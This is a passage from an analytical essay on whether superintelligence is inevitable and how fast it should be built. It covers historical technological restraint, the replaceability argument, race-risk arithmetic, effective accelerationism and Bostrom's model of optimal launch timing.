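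AI Impacts says its biggest reason for doubt is that the people who made these decisions might not have gained much by deciding otherwise. Most of the benefit from cleaner air or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, and a drug company already selling every dose it could make had little to gain from finishing two months sooner. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep a large share of the value they create. The three cases therefore show more clearly that societies gave up something valuable than that companies or governments resisted temptation.

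Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including gene drives, genetically modified food, fracking and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace adds that even technologies without opponents can arrive late. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. She infers from this that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

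She argues that safety researchers had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down while taking on technical problems that may be just as hard. She has no firm view on whether anyone should slow it down, but thinks the first guess should be a strong "probably" and that people should think hard before ruling it out. She also objects to treating temporary delays as worthless. Her list is an informal brainstorm, and some entries are weak. Fracking, for example, became a huge industry in the United States. But a fatalist who claims that slowing a valuable technology would be unprecedented has to explain why most of the list doesn't count.

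Both sides also have to allow for biases in the evidence. Historians probably undercount restraint, because a technology that people built leaves factories, patents and customers, while one they abandoned early may leave only a few memos or no record at all. Secret breaches, on the other hand, can make restraint look more common than it was. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from scientists who defected or talked after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a better-kept secret would still look like compliance. Some apparent restraint may also be lack of interest. Grace herself wonders whether certain banned weapons just aren't useful.

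### Conditions for restraint, and whether superintelligence meets them

Five conditions recur in these cases. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable:

| Case | Visible activity | Few suppliers | Substitutes | Shared fear | Low military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | Yes | For protected allies | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons | No | No | For nuclear powers | Partly | Disputed |
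| Cloning and heritable editing | No | No | Mostly | Moral objection more than fear | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | No | Few laboratories at first | No | Among researchers | No |
| CFCs | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some countries | Mostly |

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Still, CFCs meet all five conditions and are the most complete success. The worst breach, by the Soviet Union, involved work that was easy to hide and that its government thought had military value. Restraint on nuclear weapons has been extensive despite their high military value, but two superpowers were willing to enforce it on other countries.

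Superintelligence only partly meets the visibility condition. Inspectors could find the large data centres that today's leading models require, but they would have more difficulty telling what the machines are doing. As AI Impacts notes, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

Only a handful of companies currently make the most advanced chips. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sees this as a significant source of leverage. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that it will last. They point to large-scale smuggling of chips into China, the likelihood that Chinese manufacturers will catch up, and better algorithms that do more with less hardware. They argue that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They are criticizing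 control of AI in general, which would have to cover a vast number of ordinary uses. Controlling only the largest projects would be easier, but would also get harder as the hardware needed for a given ability shrinks.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest, though for another purpose, that openly available models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough substitutes for most business and for core military functions. If so, AI as a whole is harder to control, but a country would also lose less by stopping short of superintelligence. The loss would still be large if, as accelerationists expect, only a superintelligence could quickly cure ageing or transform the economy.

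Many experts fear superintelligence, but far from all of the people who would have to act on that fear share it. Carlsmith warns that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not want an agreement. The taboo on nuclear weapons developed after people had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even then, according to Asterisk, it took three decades and several alarms to build a strong system of controls. Governments will have far less time to control superintelligence if forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027 are right.

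Low military value is the condition for restraint that superintelligence most clearly fails, at least in the view of governments that expect to control it. Grace points out that a system that destroyed its makers would be worth less than nothing to them, and that no economic force pushes people to build machines they know to be useless. Its military appeal therefore depends on whether governments believe they could keep control of it.

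## What follows if someone else would build it anyway

Many people in the AI industry have concluded that if someone will build superintelligence whatever any one company or engineer decides, they may as well build it themselves. Some have concluded that they ought to. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and by the end of the year he, Musk and several others had founded OpenAI.

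### From "it will happen" to "I may help"

The replaceability argument, as philosophers sometimes call it, runs as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not I help.
2. So my helping will not make the outcome any worse.
3. An act that does not make the outcome worse is not wrong.
4. So I may help.

This argument shows only that I may help. To show that I *should*, its second premise would have to say that my helping makes the outcome better, perhaps because superintelligence will arrive sooner or in safer hands. But then my contribution has to matter, and the original argument depended on the claim that it doesn't.

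Barnett and colleagues think that people can only hasten the AI revolution or leave it to someone else. Hastening it changes when it happens, so by their own account helping makes a difference. They also leave out slowing it down, although they accept elsewhere that people can delay a technology. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, accepts the general idea that technology shapes society. But Keller complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that Barnett and colleagues argue for inevitability at length and spend only "a paragraph and a half of possibilities" on whether the result is desirable, although their case for hastening depends on that.

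Anthropic relies on the "should" version. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call its strategy a "calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They add that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that the company takes full responsibility for what it does. Anthropic therefore defends taking part by claiming that it improves the outcome, not by using inevitability as an excuse. That claim could turn out to be false. The argument also depends on powerful AI coming regardless, and this condition is sometimes stated as fact. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable".

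### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (in Polish, Glover, 2003) describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. The argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, and it is disturbing because a hired killer could use it too.

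Glover first deals with people who say their act makes no difference when they mean it makes a small one. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

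The same principle applies to the date of superintelligence. If a thousand equally useful engineers together bring it forward by a year, each one's share is nearly nine hours. Around 60,000 people die in that time, so the share isn't trivial to someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases or to someone who expects it to kill everyone.

Divisibility doesn't help if the engineer is perfectly replaceable, though. If the company immediately hires someone just as good, refusing the job doesn't change the date.

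People often respond to the argument that someone else would do it anyway by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned like that. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover answers that the question has to describe the act fully, including what other people will do. The scientist is taking a job that someone equally able would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did so, things would be no worse than if they had refused. Leaving out what others will do can lead to terrible advice. For example, a state might disarm because the world would be better if all states did, and its neighbours might then destroy it.

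He doesn't think fairness settles the matter either. If someone stops helping to push a car, the others have to push harder, but staying at home on election day doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on the paper, points out that a person who cares about fairness may object even when nobody else has to do more. In any case, AI companies are more like the people pushing the car, because a company that keeps building gives its rivals more to lose by stopping.

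Glover argues that the side effects of taking the job often do defeat the excuse. The scientist could have done something useful instead, while the person who would have replaced him may not care about being useful. Refusing on principle can make the work less respectable among colleagues. A scientist who accepts the job but plans to work slowly has to keep lying, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. Effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. For example, a party that loses votes looks like a loser, and so loses more. An engineer who publicly leaves an AI company might similarly make it easier for the next one to leave. But most resignations attract little attention, and Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers may have good reason to take the job.

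In such a case, Glover accepts the excuse. He considers an alternative he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. He objects that someone who refuses when refusing makes things worse puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Bernard Williams, whose work Glover is answering, thought this objection ignores integrity, because it matters what *I* do as well as what happens. Drago is closer to Williams. He compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders", and holds people responsible for their choices whatever the incentives.

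Engineers who agree with Williams can reject the third premise of the replaceability argument. Those who agree with Glover still have to check the second premise, which is rarely true for a whole company.

### A company that withdraws

If one of three equally careful leading companies withdraws, this changes only when superintelligence arrives. In an example with invented numbers, it arrives six months later, and the extra safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19 per cent. The withdrawal has removed a twentieth of the danger, but it has also delayed any cures by six months, during which some 31 million people will die. Accelerationists and their opponents disagree about whether the lower risk or the delay matters more, but neither can say that the withdrawal makes no difference.

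Now suppose that the company is more careful than its rivals. If it stays in the race, the total risk is

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × R,

where *p* is its chance of winning, *r* is the risk if it wins and R is the risk if a rival does. If it withdraws, a rival wins for certain. The rival may take more care than before, because it has more time and one competitor fewer. With R at 20 per cent, withdrawing is safer if the rivals' risk falls below the figure in the last column:

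| Company's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Total risk if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19.5% |
| 30% | 18% | 19.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% |

A company that is twice as careful as its rivals and has a 30 per cent chance of winning cuts the risk by three percentage points if its presence affects nobody else, which is a serious argument for staying in the race. But if the company is unlikely to win, or is only slightly more careful, its presence does more harm than good if it makes the others even a little more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams that do not know their own capability, each team takes less care as the number of teams grows.

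The sum leaves out other ways a careful company might help, such as publishing safety methods that its rivals copy or showing governments what to require of everyone. It also treats *r* as fixed, although a company may have to become less careful to keep up. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people best placed to estimate them have money and careers at stake.

### "Better us than them"

Altman wanted to beat Google to AI, and Musk feared the company too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk writing in 2016 that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Former OpenAI executives later founded Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about, which is a spiral in Glover's sense. If Drago is right that OpenAI's early decisions brought general AI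 much closer, people who thought AI was unstoppable helped speed up its development.

The same reasoning also makes it hard for a company to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy, in which the company warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

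According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If they are right, the current pace of development is inevitable for any company acting alone, but not necessarily for all of them together. Companies would then have a reason to campaign for rules that bind them all. They can do this whether or not they keep building. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and put its effort into advocating a pause.

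Glover thought that a scientist who took the weapons job could still campaign against such work, but that many people would see the scientist as a hypocrite. AI companies that warn about their own products have the same problem. But governments consult these companies largely because they build the most advanced systems, so a company that stopped might soon lose its influence as well as its revenue.

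### Recruiting for an inevitable cause

Barnett and colleagues end their essay with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago argues that this shows they don't truly believe their cause is inevitable, because people who did would not need to do anything about it. Marx held that the workers' revolution was a law of history, but wrote a pamphlet to help start one. Calvin kept preaching even though he taught that God had already decided whom to save.

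People can consistently believe that an event is inevitable and still work towards it, and the charge that they can't comes close to the idle argument. Someone who is certain that a railway will reach a town can still buy land beside the line, apply to drive the trains or lobby for an earlier opening. Mechanize's founders can likewise want to profit from an event they think nobody can prevent, get credit for it or make it happen sooner. Calvin, who believed in predestination, could have seen his preaching as the means by which God saved people.

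But taking a share of something can be wrong even when wanting it is rational. Someone who is sure that a mob will empty a shop is still not entitled to take a television from it. And if Mechanize's founders want engineers to help the technology arrive sooner, they can't consistently tell those engineers that their work makes no difference.

Drago is more convincing when he argues that Mechanize has to persuade engineers because the best ones are scarce. The more a company will pay for a particular researcher, the less likely that somebody just as good is waiting for the job. The replaceability argument is therefore weakest for the people AI companies most want to hire.

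### Can belief in inevitability make itself true?

A forecast can come true because people act on it. Talk of inevitability should change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does best to race whatever it expects of the other. But it could be decisive in a trust dilemma, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum proposed, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. A country that puts the chance at 40 per cent should therefore hold back, but it should race if forecasters persuade it that the chance is only 30 per cent.

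O'Sullivan, a lecturer in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, describes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* how a similar process could work through money and careers. Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies where they expect the future to happen, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. Other kinds of AI research run short of money and researchers. The prediction then comes true, "not because the prediction was accurate, but because it commanded resources".

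O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" and says the fundamental question is who benefits. His answer is the companies, which can use the forecast to justify enormous valuations, resist regulation and present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. That may be so, but a forecast can be both profitable and correct, and people with nothing to sell make this one too. One of his examples also fits his argument badly. He complains that President Biden's executive order on AI reserved its most forceful obligations for the largest models, but those obligations fell on the companies he thinks the forecast protects. His account of how money follows belief is plausible, but to show that it explains the growth of AI, he would have to separate the effect of the forecast from that of products people pay for.

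The evidence that such rhetoric is common is stronger. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analysed six hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: AI has tremendous potential benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies' AI promotes American values. Leach also sees a contradiction in calling AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stifle it. (A witness could escape this by arguing that regulation would only move the work abroad.)

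Leach presents inevitability as an idea that spread from industry to the senators, but the quotations don't establish that direction. William Dally of NVIDIA told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", after Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Dally was also talking about algorithms that developers had already published, and his claim is much easier to defend for those than for superintelligence. Leach acknowledges that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable, and infers the assumption from how Altman described his company's options. The paper doesn't report how often each theme came up, and it gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Transcripts also can't show whether senators who thought a pause was hopeless would otherwise have supported one.

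*The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares one text from each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms to marginalised people. The paper examines what future each text imagines, whose interests and values it favours, what role it gives to science, and how much power it leaves people to change course. It concludes that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the group's own remedy, which is an international "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community control for DAIR.

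The "unless" makes this less striking than it sounds. Warning that a disaster will happen unless someone acts is not fatalism, and MIRI calls for an off switch because it thinks governments could still use one. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite earlier research that found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. This is better evidence that the idea has reached governments, though Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they have not shown how it does so.

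Altman's email comes closer to showing an effect, because it was private and he acted on it. He decided that nobody could stop AI, and then proposed a project to build it. But he was writing to a potential backer who feared Google's AI company, so the argument may have been partly a pitch, and he might have started a laboratory anyway. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could tell some legislators, investors or engineers, chosen at random, that superintelligence is inevitable, tell others that it is not, and compare what they then support. Believing that superintelligence is coming wouldn't necessarily make people want to build it. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts an intelligence explosion in 2027 but advocates a slowdown.

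## The case for building it quickly

Accelerationists want to beat a rival state, but they also have reasons for haste that would apply even if the world had a single government. Some hold that nature tends towards greater intelligence and that people should help it along. Others argue that people would die because of delay, and Bostrom has tried to weigh those deaths against the risk of catastrophe.

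### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes how a user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, which baffled some people. Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist who has since founded a hardware company. The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI.

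The founders explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in 2022. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to absorb and dissipate more of it. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy.
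2. Life does this by making copies of itself, and intelligence helps living things find more energy.
3. Companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. People should therefore speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

Even if the physics is right, the fourth step does not follow from the first three, because they are about what happens and it is about what people should do. A reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that the universe wills her death so that her nitrogen and phosphorus can nourish younger living things. The doctor could be right about the nutrients, and the woman would still have good reason to want the treatment.

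Accelerationists can reach their conclusion only if they also assume that more intelligence, or more captured energy, is good in itself. People can believe that, but thermodynamics doesn't support it.

It is also unclear what going against the universe would mean. A commenter on *The slow death of the accelerationist* remarks that altruists and regulators are part of nature too. A government that bans superintelligence obeys the laws of physics just as much as a company that builds it. Haste would not necessarily capture more energy in the long run either, since a cautious civilisation that survives could capture far more than a reckless one that destroys itself.

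The *Notes* contain a better argument that does not rely on physics. Regulators work with crude models of a society too complex for anyone to control from the top, whereas many competing experiments can discover what works. The founders cite a theorem of the biologist R. A. Fisher, which they take to show that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. For most technologies this is a strong case against heavy regulation. If one company's design fails, its rivals learn from it and customers go elsewhere. But this works only if rivals and customers survive the failure, so accelerationists also have to show that an AI disaster would be small enough to learn from.

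Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) reaches similar conclusions and honours Verdon, under his pseudonym, as one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen credits markets and technology with lifting people out of poverty. He also claims that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, are a form of murder. By that reasoning, releasing an AI that kills people is presumably murder too, but Andreessen does not attempt to compare the deaths caused by delay with those caused by release.

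### Machines as heirs

Andreessen expects humans to remain the masters of their technology. The founders of e/acc are less attached to that outcome and declare "no particular allegiance" to biology. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. Someone with this view might consider a superintelligence that replaced humanity a success.

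The *Notes* compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They add that humans would never have evolved if every species in our ancestry had feared its successors. This gives us a reason to be glad that our ancestors had descendants unlike themselves, but it does not show that those ancestors would have had any reason to welcome a competitor that wiped them out.

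A superintelligence might also have no experiences at all. Bostrom calls a world full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them "a Disneyland without children". The founders answer that such "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones in evolution, but offer no evidence for this. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay by a supporter of rapid development, dismisses the worry as confused because the worry assumes that only biological matter can give rise to moral value. That assumption may be mistaken, but even if machines can be conscious, the particular machines that replaced us might not be, or they might suffer, or spend eternity on something worthless. People who want a worthy successor to humanity therefore have a reason to take their time choosing one.

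The successor view exposes a gap in some arguments for caution. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* reconstructs the usual argument that although delay would take some years of life from people alive today, it lowers the risk of losing all future generations, which matters vastly more. But a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally should also count the welfare of AI successors, and there could be a great many of them. To favor delay, that utilitarian must also argue that these successors would probably have worse lives than humans, or lives not worth counting. Non-utilitarians can favor delay simply because they want humanity to survive.

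### The movement in 2026

By 2026 few people still called themselves e/acc. *The slow death of the accelerationist* judges the movement mostly dead and suggests that it lost its appeal because AI became ordinary. Believing in AI had set its members apart in the summer of 2024, but two years later everyone agreed that AI mattered, and many people associated it with job losses and mediocre apps. A commenter on the essay thinks the movement faded because it won, since it had wanted an unregulated technology sector and had allied itself with Donald Trump's supporters, who then took power.

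Verdon is still making the case. He has debated Vitalik Buterin, who argues for a rival version called d/acc that favours defensive technologies. In July 2026 Verdon gave the physicist Steve Hsu a long interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, with chapter titles such as "Accelerate or Die".

Meanwhile, fast development has gained much more powerful supporters. In the critical essay *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) argues that beliefs once confined to the fringes of the industry are now mainstream. Her main example is SpaceX, whose pitch to investors before it went public in June relied heavily on the claim that the industry is close to AGI or superintelligence. In *P(doom)*, Mathur (2026) describes a September post in which an account linked to the US Department of War declared that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Neither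 example shows that e/acc persuaded anyone. A company raising money has its own reasons to promise superintelligence soon, and the post attacks opponents of accelerationism without endorsing accelerationism itself.

### The cost of delay

One argument for speed rests on the lives lost to delay rather than on the will of the universe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people will continue to die every day, eventually including everyone now alive.

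He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that age roughly 0.07 per cent of people die each year, and if the rate never rose, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone with probability *x* then raises life expectancy if

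(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The general version uses yearly death rates, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁. With a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. An immediate launch is better than never launching if the risk is below

1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

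The result depends heavily on how much longer or better life becomes:

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence cured many diseases but not ageing, and people gained only 20 years of life, the tolerable risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 33 per cent. That is still far more than most people would accept for a new technology.

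The 97 per cent figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom later introduces a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which he calls medium. Applying that rate to this calculation, with no change in the quality of life, lowers the tolerable risk to about 44 per cent.

In a footnote, he says that the risk could stand for the expected *fraction* of people who die, which has a stranger consequence that critics have pointed out. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, which is more than 40, so the formula recommends the launch. Most people would call that mass murder. A gamble in which everyone has the same chance of surviving seems less unfair, but the formula gives the two the same value.

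### How long to wait

Developers can usually delay launching superintelligence instead of choosing between launching it today and never launching it, just as a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons have improved. Bostrom therefore goes on to model how long to wait.

A simplified version shows how it works. Each person has a 2.5 per cent chance per year of dying from ordinary causes, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. The risk that a launch would end in catastrophe is *p*, and safety research reduces it at a rate *k*. If everyone waits another year, the risk falls by about *k* × *p*. In the same year 2.5 per cent of people die, and they lose what they would have had from a launch, which had a chance of 1 − *p* of going well. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

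*k* × *p* > 0.025 × (1 − *p*).

With a *k* of 10 per cent a year, the two sides are equal when *p* is 20 per cent. Waiting another year then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people lose a future that was 80 per cent likely, an expected loss of 2 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, people should wait the roughly nine years it takes to fall to 20 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, they should launch at once.

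Bostrom's own model also counts the years that people live while they wait, and treats 10 per cent as the fall over a whole year. His waits are slightly longer, at 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent and eight months from 20 per cent. His formula gives these results for other cases:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
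| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The table in Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years in place of 31, the same as for a starting risk of 80 per cent. This looks like a misprint.)

The case for a long wait before launch is strongest when safety research progresses slowly, but not too slowly. If progress is very fast, the danger soon passes. If there is hardly any progress, people might as well take the gamble while they are still alive to benefit. Someone pessimistic about alignment research could therefore favour an immediate launch, even at a risk of 50 per cent.

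The model's recommended launch date also comes before the system is safe. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the recommended launch is after 9.4 years, when the system still has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on these specific figures, which change with his assumptions. A discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the wait of 9.4 years to 11.3 years. It has a much larger effect in the case where a 50 per cent risk falls by 1 per cent a year, changing the answer from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. If life after success would also be twice as good, the answer is again to launch immediately. And if superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60, the wait under his basic formula would be almost 20 years instead of 9.4.

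The death rate causes a bigger problem. If 2.5 per cent of 8 billion people died each year, that would be 200 million deaths, or nearly 550,000 a day. The true figure, which Bostrom quotes, is 170,000 a day, or about 0.8 per cent of people a year. The average person has 40 years left because most people are unlikely to die soon and likely to die later, but the model spreads the risk evenly over time. This doesn't affect the 97 per cent, which depends only on life expectancy, but it overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the best wait under the simplified rule is 19 years instead of nine when the risk starts at 50 per cent, and ten years instead of none when it starts at 20 per cent. Those waits are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but a more realistic death rate would still make the paper's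 recommended waits noticeably longer.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He calls this a "safety windfall", and it is the main reason a late pause is so often the best choice in his model. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

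In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent for the year after that, before progress slows again. The risk falls by 48 per cent in the first 1.3 years with the finished system, compared with 41 per cent in the five years before. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best plan is to pause for those 1.3 years. If it starts at 20 per cent, a pause of less than four months is enough.

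Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could make AGI arrive sooner. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, they should get to AGI immediately and then pause for about four years. The total wait would be two years shorter than if AGI arrived on schedule, but by his figures the risk at launch would be higher, at about 20 per cent instead of 15. Hurrying is still the better choice in his model because the calculation includes the deaths that would occur during those two years and discounts the future.

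He then lets developers test the system as they go. They start without knowing how dangerous it is, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A dangerous system is more likely to fail, and he assumes that developers act on the results, so a failure makes them wait longer. In this scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers launch early when the tests go well.

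The windfall is an assumption about research that nobody has done yet, so the model can't be evidence that a late pause would work better than an early one. It is also unclear who would pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any lead is currently a small number of months, which would cover the shorter pauses that come out best in his model but not one of 1.3 years, let alone four. Longer pauses would require rivals to cooperate, which might be difficult just after a race to AGI. Bostrom does suggest that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

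He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. If governments exempt national security, AI research may move into the military, where there is less public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends. A temporary halt could also become permanent. These are possibilities, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are. He mentions some possible benefits too, such as more money for safety research, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

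### Future generations

The 2026 paper surprised people who knew Bostrom's earlier work, because he had argued almost the opposite in "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises the reasoning. Faster technological progress might save billions of lives, but human extinction would prevent people from ever settling space, where more than 10²³ people could eventually live. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is therefore worth more than any number of lives that faster progress could save today.

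The two papers are compatible because their calculations include different people. The 2003 paper takes an impersonal view, which includes everyone who might ever live. In the simplified rule for waiting, the risk of waiting a year on the person-affecting view is the chance that a person now alive dies before the launch, which the model puts at 2.5 per cent. On the impersonal view, it is roughly the chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure) and safety research cuts the AI risk by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the AI risk falls to 1 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that takes 39 years, compared with nine on the person-affecting view.

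*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier model of the same choice, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish developers who care about their own survival would accept more. Better safety techniques might not always help, because they could tempt such developers to deploy AGI sooner.

People with a moderate concern for future generations can have reason to want a longer wait, without caring equally about everyone who might ever live. In one version of Bostrom's basic model, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 6.

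One reply in the essay against the longtermist argument is that an asteroid would leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. The essay calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be terrible for 8 billion people but would not leave the universe empty. This is a more cautious form of the successor view, and it has the same weakness, because the AI civilisation would have to contain something valuable to make up for what was lost.

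Another reply is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and the benefits of delaying AI might fade over time. That is a good reason to distrust most claims about the distant future, but it is less persuasive about extinction, because we can be fairly sure that extinction would be permanent.

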